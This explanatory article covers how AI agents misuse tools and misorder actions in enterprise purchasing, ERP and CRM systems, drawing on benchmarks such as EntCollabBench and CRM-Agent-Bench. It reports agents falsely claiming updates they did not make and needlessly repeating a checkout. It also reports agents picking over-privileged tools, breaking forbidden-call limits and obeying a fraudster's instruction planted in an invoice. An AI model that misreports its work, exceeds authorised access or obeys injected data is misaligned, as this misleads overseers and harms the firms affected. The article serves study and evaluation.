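# How AI agents fail in enterprise systems: inappropriate tool use and unintended sequences of actions

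## What does an AI agent do in an enterprise system, and what counts as a failure?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Its tools let it change things, whereas a chatbot without tools can only produce text. Companies now give agents tools for the business software that holds their purchase orders, invoices, stock levels, customer accounts and service tickets. An agent with these tools can use one wrongly, or carry out actions in an order or combination that nobody intended. To recognise either failure, readers need to know roughly how the loop works and how a firm buys things.

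A tool call is a request from the agent to a function, a programming interface (API) or a user interface. It has a name and parameters, and it returns a result. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) gives an example modelled on SAP S/4HANA, a business system for large companies. The user wants a purchase order and then a goods receipt, which is the record that the goods have arrived. The agent first calls a search tool, which returns the fields that a purchase order needs and the codes that each field accepts. It then calls the tool POST on the collection PurchaseOrder, with parameters for supplier 4711, order type NB (the code for a standard order) and one line for five units of material M-001. The call returns the status code 201, which means that the system has created the record, and the document number 4500001234. The model puts that number into its next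 call, which posts the goods receipt. Khan and Farea used a mock layer that validates calls, not a live SAP system, but a call to a live system has the same parts.

The model only writes the request. The software around it, called the harness, sends the request on and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Harnesses differ a good deal. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), which introduced the ERP-Bench test, compared three of them. One lets the agent write code against the API, another lets it operate web pages in a browser, and the third gives it only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. A purchase order that takes one API call takes many clicks and keystrokes on a screen, any of which can go wrong.

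### Records and their states

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is the software a firm uses to record and run its purchasing, sales, stock, production and accounts. Each record in it is one stored business object, such as a customer, a purchase order or an invoice. Rana and Ivanov describe the ERP system as a system of record, the authoritative database for a process. If it holds a confirmed order for five machines, the warehouse, the accountants and every connected program will act as though the firm has ordered five machines, even if nobody wanted them.

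Records in an enterprise system move through states. Microsoft's *Approve and confirm purchase orders* describes an approval process that a firm can switch on in Dynamics 365. A purchase order then starts as a draft, goes into review, and is approved or rejected. An approved order is next confirmed, meaning the vendor has agreed to it, and then finalized, after which nobody can change it. If the firm leaves the process off, an order is "Approved" as soon as someone creates it, so that status doesn't prove that a manager reviewed it. A separate status tracks the goods and the bill, and Microsoft's *Purchase order overview* lists its values as open order, received, invoiced and canceled. The supplier's bill also has its own states. Odoo's *Control policies* explains that in Odoo, an open-source ERP system, the bill starts as a draft, an employee confirms it, and it carries a "Paid" banner once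 someone has registered the payment.

Records usually move forward easily but become harder to move back with each state. In Dynamics 365, a user cannot delete a confirmed order and can cancel only the quantity that the firm has not yet received or been invoiced for. In Microsoft's example, three of the five units ordered have arrived, so the user can cancel two. Accounting entries are even harder to undo. According to Frappe's *Immutable Ledger*, cancelling a transaction in ERPNext, another open-source system, leaves the original ledger entries in place and adds reverse entries dated to the day of cancellation. The same rule blocks backdating. Once someone has posted a stock movement for an item, nobody can post one with an earlier date for that item, so a user who enters two movements in the wrong order cannot simply add the earlier one afterwards.

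Software makers build these obstacles on purpose. Frappe's *Immutable ledger in ERPNext* gives the audit trail as the reason users normally cannot delete a cancelled document, which is still needed to explain the ledger rows that came from it. Some tax authorities go further and require firms to prove that nobody can alter a posted entry. Odoo's *Data inalterability check report* describes how Odoo can compute a digital fingerprint of each entry for this purpose, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data. Reversing an entry also does not undo consequences outside the database, such as a bank transfer that has gone through or a lorry that the supplier has already loaded.

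### One purchase, done correctly

The example from here on is a single purchase, taken mostly from Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*. A fictional company, Fabrikam, buys five machine tools from a supplier, Contoso, at 8,000 each. Microsoft's example leaves out the approval and the payment, so those steps follow GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide for US federal agencies by the audit office of the US Congress.

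| Step | What happens | What the step protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The production manager asks for five machines. | Purchases that no department needs |
| Approval | An official with authority over the budget agrees. | Spending that nobody authorised or that the budget cannot cover |
| Purchase order | A purchasing clerk sends the supplier an order: five machines, 8,000 each, 40,000 in all. | Disputes over what the two firms agreed |
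| Goods receipt | A worker in the receiving department counts the machines and enters 5. | Paying for goods that never came, or came damaged |
| Supplier invoice | The accounts payable coordinator enters the supplier's bill. | Losing track of a claim, or entering the same claim twice |
| Match | The system compares order, receipt and invoice. | Bills for more units, or a higher price, than the firm agreed to |
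| Payment | A designated person authorises the transfer. | Early, duplicate or improper payments |

The match shows why the order of the steps matters. Contoso's invoice is for five machines at 8,100 each. The quantity agrees with the receipt, and the unit price is 1.25% above the order, within the 8% Fabrikam allows, so the line passes and the coordinator can post the invoice. The quantity check would have failed if the receiving worker had counted three machines, and there would have been no receipt to compare if the worker had entered nothing. So the receipt has to come before the match, and the match before the payment. Rules like these are called ordering constraints. In Microsoft's background story, Fabrikam had been paying its vendors without noticing short or missing deliveries, and was writing off assets as a result.

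A firm also normally spreads these steps over several people. GAO's *Financial Management* reports that in June 1998 more than 1,800 employees of the US Air Force and the Defense Finance and Accounting Service could enter contract details, invoices, receiving reports and payment addresses, which was everything a fraudulent payment required. The auditors held that no single person should control all key aspects of a transaction without compensating controls. An agent with the tools for ordering, receiving and paying is in much the same position as those employees. It has no motive to steal, but a single misunderstanding can affect every step, with no second person to notice.

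### Two kinds of failure

Inappropriate tool use means calling the wrong tool, passing wrong parameters, acting on the wrong record, making an unnecessary call or exceeding what the firm authorised. If the agent creates the Fabrikam order with the right supplier and price but the wrong quantity, 50, a format check will not catch the error because 50 is a valid number. That mistake may cost 360,000. In an example from Khan and Farea, a model enters the order type as NORMAL, although the system only accepts codes such as NB. This is also inappropriate tool use, but their mock layer rejects the call, so the agent loses only a little time and can try again.

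Unintended sequencing means departing from the sequence of actions that the task or business process requires, by reordering, skipping, repeating or adding actions. People do this too. In a second example from Microsoft, a worker at Fabrikam's Malaysian division is interrupted while receiving a delivery, and a colleague enters the supplier's invoice before anyone has posted the receipt. The match fails, although the goods are in the building. An agent handling the five machine tools could make the same mistake by calling its invoice tool before its receipt tool, even though it had permission for both calls and each one named the right record and carried the right values.

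Khan and Farea draw a similar but narrower distinction between "parametric" constraints, which concern the valid fields and codes of a call, and "sequential" constraints, which concern what comes next. A call for fifty machines is still the wrong call even though it satisfies every parametric constraint in their sense, since the field exists and accepts the value.

Some of the costliest failures meet both definitions. Say the agent pays Contoso's invoice while the machines are still in transit. The payment call is valid on its own, with the right supplier, invoice and amount, but it is a sequencing failure because the payment came before the goods receipt. It is also inappropriate tool use. Under the traditional procedure that GAO describes, the official who authorises a payment must first determine that the goods have arrived and conform to the order. Until then nobody has the authority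 to pay, so the agent's call exceeds what the firm authorised.

Whether the ERP system refuses such a payment depends on its settings. By default, Odoo allows a bill for goods only after something has arrived, but it also offers a policy that allows the bill as soon as the order is confirmed. The three-way match is off unless the firm switches it on. Even with the match on, if a user raises the quantity on a draft bill, Odoo sets the status to "Exception" but does not block the change, since there might be a valid reason for it. Microsoft notes that Dynamics 365 can likewise continue processing an invoice with a failed match if the firm does not require approval for discrepancies.

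This leniency is partly justified, because paying before delivery is sometimes correct. Vendors may ask for a prepayment, and Microsoft provides an action for it. US agencies could use a procedure named "fast pay", which GAO describes as paying first and verifying receipt afterwards. At the time, it covered invoices of up to $25,000 from suppliers with a good record who had agreed to replace faulty goods, where distance and poor communications made it impractical to wait for proof of acceptance. Outside such exceptions, a federal statute reproduced by FindLaw limits payments under a government contract to the value of what the contractor has already delivered. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) counts preventing early payments among the essential controls even where an agency pays without an invoice. So the same call with the same parameters can be routine at one firm and a failure at another, depending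 on a policy that the agent may or may not have access to.

### What the records show, and what the log shows

Both failures differ from a wrong answer. If a buyer asks when the machines will arrive and the agent gives the wrong week, the records are unchanged and the buyer can look up the date. The buyer may act on the wrong date, but that is a separate step taken by a person. Both failures also differ from a software crash. When a call to Odoo's programming interface fails, the system returns an error code and discards whatever the call had changed, according to Odoo's *External JSON-2 API*. The order for fifty machines produces no error code because the software carries out the agent's request.

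A crash can, however, lead to a sequencing failure, because each call to that interface takes effect on its own and a program cannot bundle several into one all-or-nothing transaction. If the connection drops after the agent has created the purchase order but before it has read the reply, the order still exists, and an agent that starts over without checking for it will create a second one. Odoo also warns that other users may change the database between two consecutive calls, a danger it highlights for reservations and payments. It advises using a single method that performs all the related operations together, where one exists.

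The trace and the end state both show what an agent did. The trace is the full log of the run, with the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The end state is the contents of the database when the agent has finished. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The trace may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the end state therefore shows whether the agent's message is true.

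The final records can also look correct when the agent has acted wrongly. Suppose the agent pays Contoso on Monday, the machines arrive on Thursday, and a worker posts the receipt that afternoon. By Friday the ERP system holds an order, a receipt, an invoice and a payment, the same set of records that a correct purchase leaves. Someone who checked only that the records exist and agree would miss the early payment, though comparing the dates might reveal it. The trace shows the payment call with no receipt before it. Test designers therefore have to choose whether to grade the final records, the agent's actions or both. Rana and Ivanov explain that ERP-Bench grades the final records and requires no particular sequence of actions. An agent can earn full marks provided that the final records obey the task's rules, match the best result achievable (in most tasks, the lowest new spending) and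 stay linked to the customer orders they serve. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent grades both records and actions. The database must show a processed refund, and the log must show that the agent called the identity check and kept the refund to 100 or less.

The same wrong action can have different causes. An agent that sends Contoso's money to the wrong bank account may have misread a supplier record, or it may have followed a sentence that a fraudster typed into an invoice. Some instructions in the data are legitimate, so telling the agent to ignore them all is not a complete solution. In ERP-Bench, for instance, the internal notes on vendors, customers and products contain operating policies that the agent has to follow. An attacker who can write to such a field can instruct the agent just as the firm's own purchasing department does. The ledger shows the same payment whether the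 agent misread a record or obeyed a fraudster, so an investigator would have to check the trace to see what the agent read before it made the payment.

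## In what ways do agents misuse tools?

An agent can misuse its tools by making a wrong call, leaving out a call that the task requires, or misreading what a tool returns. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sorts failed calls into selection errors (the agent picks a wrong tool, invents one or omits one) and argument errors (the values are malformed, missing, wrong or fabricated). A firm also needs to know whether its software will reject a faulty call or carry it out. Some errors nearly always produce an error message, while others leave a record that looks normal.

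### A simulated company of eleven agents

Many of the clearest examples come from EntCollabBench, a simulated company that Yu, Wang and colleagues built in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026). It has eleven agents in six departments: IT, human resources, customer service, shared services, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent has its own role and memory, and only the tools for that role. The HR agent can change HR cases but not IT incidents, and the server rejects calls from an agent without the right identity token. To get work done in another department, an agent has to send a colleague a request through a delegation tool and include whatever the colleague needs to know.

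Of the 300 tasks, 200 are workflow tasks, in which agents change records in eight simulated systems for IT tickets, HR cases, customer cases, code, email, calendars, chat and files. In the other 100, specialists in finance, law and procurement decide whether a request complies with policy, which changes no business records. Sixty of the tasks run in several stages, and if one stage fails, all later stages count as failed.

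Yu and colleagues had three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade each run by comparing each agent's trace and the database changes with a reference solution, then voting. A task counted as solved only if every agent involved passed. The three judges were also among the twelve models tested, so small differences in score deserve some caution, although the judges had hard evidence in the database changes.

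| Model | Workflow, one stage (%) | Workflow, several stages (%) | Approval, one stage (%) | Approval, several stages (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.25 | 50.00 | 78.75 | 25.00 | 62.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.50 | 45.00 | 80.00 | 30.00 | 57.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.50 | 50.00 | 78.75 | 35.00 | 52.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.88 | 45.00 | 63.75 | 35.00 | 47.67 |
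| GPT-5.4 | 40.62 | 5.00 | 67.50 | 30.00 | 42.33 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30.63 | 15.00 | 51.25 | 20.00 | 33.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.38 | 7.50 | 67.50 | 40.00 | 32.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.62 | 22.50 | 52.50 | 5.00 | 31.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19.38 | 15.00 | 45.00 | 5.00 | 24.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 1.88 | 2.50 | 52.50 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 23.75 | 12.50 | 8.75 | 0.00 | 16.67 |
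| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.50 | 5.00 | 7.67 |

The workflow columns are the most relevant to tool misuse because only those tasks change records. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78.33% of the stages in the multi-stage workflow tasks but only half of the tasks from beginning to end. GPT-5.4 scored 5% because many of its runs reached the last stage and then failed on the emails and calendar events needed to finish the task.

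### Wrong tools and malformed parameters

*World of Workflows* (2026) tested whether models could predict the right tool calls in ServiceNow, a platform for IT service desks and similar work. In about 60% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the wrong tool, often a general search that works on any table. An unnecessary search does little harm, but calling the wrong tool can do a lot of harm if that tool changes data. For example, if a buyer at Fabrikam asks for a change to the Contoso order and the agent calls the tool that creates orders, Fabrikam ends up with two orders.

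The ERP system would normally accept that call, because it has no way to check which tool the buyer's request required. It rejects a wrong choice only if the tool doesn't exist, the agent lacks permission or the call breaks some other rule. Agents now seem to invent tools only rarely. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen models on customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a firm's customer records, and only two of 8,880 runs ended in an error because the agent had called a nonexistent tool.

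Software catches malformed parameters far more reliably. ServiceNow identifies each record by an internal code, the sys_id, but the models in *World of Workflows* kept supplying the name or number a person would use. Usernames accounted for 73.5% of the failures on the user field, and incident numbers for 91.2% of the failures on the incident field. An agent in EntCollabBench tried to book a meeting using the calendar identifier alice@techcorp.com instead of alice-primary. The system returned an error saying the user could not be found, and the agent gave up. The order type NORMAL in Khan and Farea's SAP example is a similar invented value.

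An agent may also invent a value and not acknowledge that the action failed. One EntCollabBench agent made up a user ID for Helen Zhou, the HR specialist, and the assignment in the database did not change. In another run, the agent reported that it had updated an assignment when the field had not changed.

### The right call with the wrong meaning

An agent can call the right tool on the right record and still enter the wrong business fact. In several EntCollabBench tasks, the agent had to link a help article to an IT incident as "applied", meaning that the article was the solution used, rather than just "suggested". One agent updated the article correctly but then sent this value under the field name link_type instead of used_as. The system still linked the right article to the right incident, but it filled in the missing used_as field with the default, "suggested".

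A stricter interface would have rejected the unknown field name, and this would have been an ordinary malformed call. Because the system used a default instead, the agent received no sign that anything was wrong. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with other fields. When a task asked for a high-priority software incident, the agent got the caller, impact, urgency and assignee right, but the incident ended up with the default category, "inquiry-help". Agents also posted urgent chat messages with normal importance because they left that field out. Not every wrong value came from a default. Some agents were told to set an HR task to "ready" but set it to "draft", which is a valid value with the wrong meaning.

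*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise API tasks, also counts it as parameter misuse when an agent puts data in the wrong field, such as a location in an event's summary. A format check would not catch this error because a summary can contain any text.

### The wrong record

One case in EntCollabBench began with a request to update an existing incident, INC_051. The agent had to set it to "in progress", assign it to a particular user and add a note. Other agents would then update a help article and link it to the incident, update an HR case, send an email and schedule a meeting, all about the same incident.

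The agent searched for INC_051 with a tool that finds incidents by number. But INC_051 is an ID, and incident numbers have a different format, so the search found nothing. Without trying another search or reporting the problem, the agent concluded that the incident did not exist and created a new one, INC_101, with the status and assignee that the user had wanted for INC_051. The agents then updated the HR case, sent the email, created the calendar event and linked the article to INC_101, leaving INC_051 unchanged.

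The agent used the wrong identifier, misread the failed search and then called a creation tool instead of an update tool. The system returned "not found" for the search but accepted the creation, because INC_101 was a valid new incident. The final summary mentioned that INC_101 was "originally requested as INC_051", so an attentive reader could have noticed the substitution. Other models made the same substitution for incidents INC_049 and INC_057, and for help articles.

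Wrong-record errors also get past permission checks. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 trials in a live business application. With their safety layer switched off, the application's ordinary checks still caught most violations, but they allowed two changes to the wrong record because the user had permission to make them and the data was in the right format. This was a small test by the developers of the safety layer, but the explanation would apply to almost any business software.

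### Unneeded calls and missing calls

One task in CRM-Agent-Bench asked for a $15.50 checkout through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly took the payment, sent the receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. The simulated customer then asked for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. Pressed for these details, the agent claimed it had fabricated its earlier, genuine result, and it later ran the entire checkout again. This left the customer with two transactions and 310 points. Every call in the second checkout succeeded because a business system often cannot distinguish an accidental duplicate from an intended second purchase. An unneeded purchase order at Fabrikam would go through for the same reason.

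A missing call is even harder for the software to detect because there is no request to reject. In EntCollabBench, agents often skipped the handoff to a colleague, even when the instruction asked for it. An HR agent would finish its own updates and never call the colleague responsible for emails and meetings, so nobody sent the emails. MiniMax-M2.7 sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, which looked like an action to a reader, but the harness never ran it. A later step that depends on the missing one may expose the omission. Otherwise, people notice it only when they look for the result.

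### Calls beyond the agent's authority

Business software is good at blocking calls that break its permission rules. When an EntCollabBench agent tried to send email from an account it was not allowed to use, the email system blocked the call and suggested the correct setting, "me". The agent abandoned the remaining work instead of trying that setting. However, a permission check can only enforce the limits the firm has put into the software, so it would not stop an agent with access to the payment tool from paying Contoso before the machines arrive.

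Banerjee and colleagues measured how often agents overstep limits of both kinds. In 165 of their tasks, they listed tools the agent must not call, data it must not pass or records it must leave alone, and they counted forbidden calls even if the tool refused them. Agents respected all of these limits in 91.2% of 2,640 runs and broke at least one in the other 232. An agent can comply by doing very little, so a high compliance rate doesn't always reflect good judgment. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest rate, 95.2%, but it made the fewest tool calls and ranked 14th of 16 models overall.

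An agent may also have permission to use every available tool but pick a more powerful one than it needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a calendar question that an agent could answer with a tool that only reads the calendar or with one that also opens the user's email and files. They built 544 scenarios, each with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and checked that any of the six could do the job. They then made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and recorded whether the agent switched to a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

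Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the business scenarios, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Failed tool calls made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The system accepts all these calls and none is a breach, but a later mistake with a more powerful tool can do more damage.

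Labelling each tool with its privilege helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that the labels cut the rate of over-privileged tool selection by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a higher-privilege tool until the agent had tried all the standard ones.

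### Misread results

A tool call can also succeed and still be useless because the agent misunderstands or ignores the result. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) counts misreading a result, an error or a status as a tool-use failure. Banerjee and colleagues describe a run, outside their main results, in which a simulated customer wanted to know the status of an order. Grok 4.6 asked for a PIN, which the task did not require. The customer made one up, and the agent tried it 18 times and was refused each time. During these attempts, the agent also looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it never told the customer and kept asking for the PIN until the run hit its time limit.

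A business system can't reject a misreading, because the model misreads the result after the call is over. The harm depends on what the agent does next. Here the customer went without an answer, whereas the agent that misread the failed search for INC_051 created a false record.

### How often agents get these tasks right

CRM-Agent-Bench has the most recent scores for CRM work. Its 555 tasks cover nine areas, including retail, customer support, payments and travel. A task counts as solved only if the run passes every applicable check, which can cover the tool calls, their parameters and order, the reply to the customer, the final records, and whether the agent did anything forbidden. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 83.60%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 82.70%, and the lowest score was 64.32%. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.35% across the sixteen models, compared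 with 77.15% for travel, the next hardest.

Most failures involved tool calls. For every model, the most common failure was a required call that was missing or had not succeeded, ranging from 54 tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 157 for Nemotron Super 3 120B. Wrong parameters were the main fault in only 5 to 14 tasks per model, but this probably understates the problem because the grader gave each failed task one label and considered missing calls first. The harness also showed the agent only one group of tools per turn, which makes a wrong choice less likely than in a system that offers all its tools at once.

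The agents' replies did not reliably reflect their actions. Banerjee and colleagues found that, for four of the models, grading the reply alone would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. The models were also inconsistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved an average of 85.53% of the tasks over three rounds, but only 78.20% in all three.

*Salesforce Koa* (2026) evaluates a Salesforce model on CRMAgentBench, a separate 97-task test with a nearly identical name, so its results are not comparable with these. Scores from older Salesforce tests such as CRMArena are not comparable either, because those tests mostly graded whether the agent found the right answer.

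Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report lower scores on 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. They ran each task 20 times and checked the final records. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 in 65.36% and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 58.31%. Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.53% of the tasks. A firm that tests an agent once on each kind of request would therefore overestimate its reliability.

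### Why accepted errors matter more

A rejected call usually changes nothing in the system, and the error message often shows the agent what to fix. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.6 working in ServiceNow through its API. Rejected calls were about as common in the tasks it completed as in those it failed, which suggests the agent usually recovered from them. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked a transfer of $1,000 from an account that held $180, and the system reported insufficient funds. The agent told the customer, who had meant $50, and then made the correct transfer.

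Li and colleagues, however, found that wrong updates accepted by the system made up only 10.3% of failures on average. They gave each failed run one main label, and 79.9% of failures were labelled "tool usage", which mostly means that the agent did not recover from an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. For Claude Opus 5, tool usage accounted for 96.4% of failures and accepted wrong updates for 2.0%. Such updates were the main fault in less than 1% of all its runs, compared with about 22% for the older o3-pro. The strongest current models, then, fail mostly by getting stuck. The true share of accepted errors is probably somewhat higher, because a run that starts with a failed search and ends with a wrong record, like the one with INC_051, could fall under either label.

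An agent that gets stuck usually leaves a problem that people can see. GPT-5.4 failed one EntCollabBench task because it mistook "the former" for a person's name and searched for a user called Former Former. It found nobody and stopped, so all three stages of the task failed. But it created no records, and its final message listed the work it had not done, so a person reading it could have restarted the job.

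INC_101 is much harder to put right. The system issued no error when the agent created it. By the end of the run it had an assignee, a linked help article, an email and a meeting, so a technician who opened it would have no obvious reason to doubt it. To repair the damage, someone would have to notice that INC_051 was still waiting, work out which incident was the real one and correct everything the other agents had attached to INC_101.

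## In what ways do agents get the order of actions wrong?

To check the order of an agent's calls, a tester needs a record of both the procedure and the calls the agent made. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) represents a procedure as an ordered list of tool calls, P = (p₁, …, pₖ), and a run as the list of calls the agent made, O = (o₁, …, oₙ). The run scores 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. This test suits a procedure that allows only one order. A purchase usually allows several, so it is easier to describe with rules about which steps must come before or after others.

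### Rules for the order of steps

People who model business processes already have a language for such rules, named Declare. A Declare model, as *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) explains, lists the constraints a process must satisfy instead of spelling out its path. Two kinds of constraint are enough for the purchase example, here in the short notation of *Stakeholder utility measures for declarative processes and their use in process comparisons* (2022):

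- prec(a, b) means that b may happen only if a has already happened on the same record.
- resp(a, b) means that whenever a happens, b must happen at some later point on the same record. Logicians write this as G(a → F b), where G stands for "always" and F for "eventually".

*AgentLTL* (2026) and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) apply rules of this kind to agents' tool calls. For Fabrikam's five machine tools, three rules might be prec(approve, order), prec(receive, pay) and resp(invoice, pay). These mean that the agent may send the order only after approval, may pay only after someone has posted the goods receipt, and must eventually pay an invoice once it is in the system. The last rule simplifies the process, since Fabrikam could also dispute the invoice.

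The table checks two runs against these rules. Both contain the same five calls, but the second pays before the goods receipt.

| Rule | Run: approve, order, receive, invoice, pay | Run: approve, order, invoice, pay, receive |
|---|---|---|
| prec(approve, order) | Holds | Holds |
| prec(receive, pay) | Holds: receipt at call 3, payment at call 5 | Broken at call 4: no receipt yet |
| resp(invoice, pay) | Holds | Holds |

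The receipt at call 5 doesn't repair the early payment. A checker can detect a broken prec rule as soon as the agent makes the call, but it can't confirm that a resp rule is broken until the run ends, because the agent might still pay. An agent that does nothing breaks none of the three rules, so a test must also require that the payment happens.

The rule also requires both actions to be on the same record. Suppose Fabrikam has two open orders with Contoso and a receipt for only one of them. An agent that pays for the other order has broken the rule, even though its trace contains a receipt followed by a payment. A test that compares only the names of the tools, like the one *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes, would miss this mistake.

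### Why some swaps are harmless

The three rules are too loose. If the agent makes each of the five calls once, 20 sequences satisfy them, including one in which Fabrikam receives and pays for the machines before it approves or orders them. Adding prec(order, receive) and prec(order, invoice) leaves two sequences, which differ only in whether the receipt or the invoice comes first.

Both of those are normal. Supplier invoices usually arrive before the goods, according to Corcentric's *3 e-invoicing steps that help ensure an accurate 3-way match*, so an agent may well enter the invoice first. This causes no harm as long as the match waits for both documents, which it did not do at Fabrikam's Malaysian division. But an agent that entered the invoice first and then waited for the machines would still fail an exact comparison with the sequence "approve, order, receive, invoice, pay".

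A rule that the purchase order must come before the goods receipt would wrongly flag some purchases as failures, even though the rule looks obvious. Workday, which makes finance and HR software, describes cases in which the goods arrive before the firm issues the order. The system then matches only the order and the invoice.

*AgentTrustCI* also has a relaxed mode, in which the agent must make the expected calls in order but may make other calls in between. An extra lookup passes, but swapping the receipt and the invoice still fails. A second payment would also pass, unless the tester has listed the payment tool as one the agent must not repeat.

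*DynSTEER* (2026) criticises evaluations that rely on a single reference path because they penalise legitimate routes. One alternative is a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves the rest free. *Characterizing traces of processes defined by precedence and response constraints* (2023) uses partial orders to work out every sequence that a set of precedence and response rules allows. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) grades agents by checking that the run achieved the required effects and respected a partial order. It accepts two or more different tools for 15.5% of its 4,651 required tool effects.

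### Skipped prerequisites and early commitments

An agent skips a prerequisite when it leaves out a step that a later step depends on. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 285 tasks based on procedural manuals in six domains. GPT-5.4 wrote checks for each task and, separately, a formal model of the manual. A solver then checked the two for contradictions, and the researchers inspected the tasks that passed.

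One of the manuals, a synthetic one, covers office hardware. If a laptop is in stock, the agent must assign a warehouse worker to fetch it and must not create a purchase order. If the laptop is out of stock and delivery would take more than seven days, the agent must look for a refurbished one in an older portal. It may issue a standard order for a new laptop only if no refurbished one has been found after 24 hours.

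An agent skips a prerequisite if it orders the new laptop without opening the portal. If it checks the portal, finds nothing and orders five minutes later, it takes both steps in the right order but commits the firm too early. A prec rule would not catch this, because it doesn't specify how long to wait. An agent can also commit too early by ignoring a status. *HINTBench* (2026) describes agents that carry on with dependent steps after a tool has reported a failure, a timeout or a pending confirmation. An agent at Fabrikam would do this if it sent the order to Contoso while the approval was still in review. Scheduling production before the parts arrive is a similar mistake.

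Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on every task and sorted 10,895 failed checks by cause. In 76% of them, the agent had not made a call that the manual required, or one that an ordering rule depended on. Calls with the wrong parameters counted as missing. Weaker models especially tended to change data before looking anything up. In one retail task, an agent that followed the manual made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and made no changes. In all five attempts, two small models, Qwen3 8.2B and Gemma4 8.0B, tried to modify the order after a single lookup.

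The 76% also depends on how many checks of each kind the tasks contained, so it doesn't mean that agents are more prone to omissions than to other mistakes. For example, in 77.1% of the failures in *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, the agent did less than a rule required. But the test applied requirements more than three times as often as prohibitions or limits, and agents broke the two kinds of rules at similar rates, 23.8% and 20.8% respectively.

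### Reversed steps

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the order of two valid requests decided the outcome. It comes from τ²-bench, which tests how an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, using tools that change a database. In retail task 27, the customer wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots for a waterproof pair. All three items belong to the same order. If the shop can't do both, the customer prefers the exchange.

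The shop accepts returns and exchanges only for orders with the status "delivered". Accepting a return changes the status of the whole order to "return requested", and accepting an exchange changes it to "exchange requested". The agent has no tool for changing the status back, so whichever request goes first blocks the other.

GPT-4.1 submitted the return first. The system accepted it at step 11 and rejected the exchange at step 12, because the order no longer counted as delivered. In another run, o4-mini submitted the exchange first. The system accepted it at step 13 and rejected the return at step 16. Both agents made the calls the benchmark expected, and each broke the shop's rule on order status once. But only o4-mini's run left the database in the state the customer preferred, so it scored 1 and GPT-4.1's run scored 0.

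GPT-4.1 could not have relied on a general rule to decide which request to submit first, because another customer might have cared more about the return. The agent had to combine the policy on order status with this customer's preference before making either call. The error message about the exchange came too late to help, because the mistake was submitting the return, which the system had accepted one step earlier.

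Ordering failures are harder to isolate in longer tasks. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests voice agents on simulated phone calls, and agents completed the task in 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones. Many complex calls require the agent to identify the right card, apply a policy step, issue or update the card, check the result and report it accurately. The paper attributes the failures to agents losing the required order. But a call with more steps also gives agents more chances to make other mistakes, so the gap can't be attributed to order alone.

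Huang and colleagues also tried to predict failures during a run. They trained a small neural network on traces labelled only as successes or failures. After each step, it estimates the risk that the run will fail, either within a chosen number of further steps or at any later point. Across four benchmarks, they set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. At that threshold, the network flagged an average of 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs before they ended, depending on the benchmark. It also ranked failing runs above successful ones more reliably than the strongest older method, by an average of 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points on a standard measure of ranking quality. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how well the network works on unfamiliar tasks and agents, or whether acting on a warning would prevent the failure.

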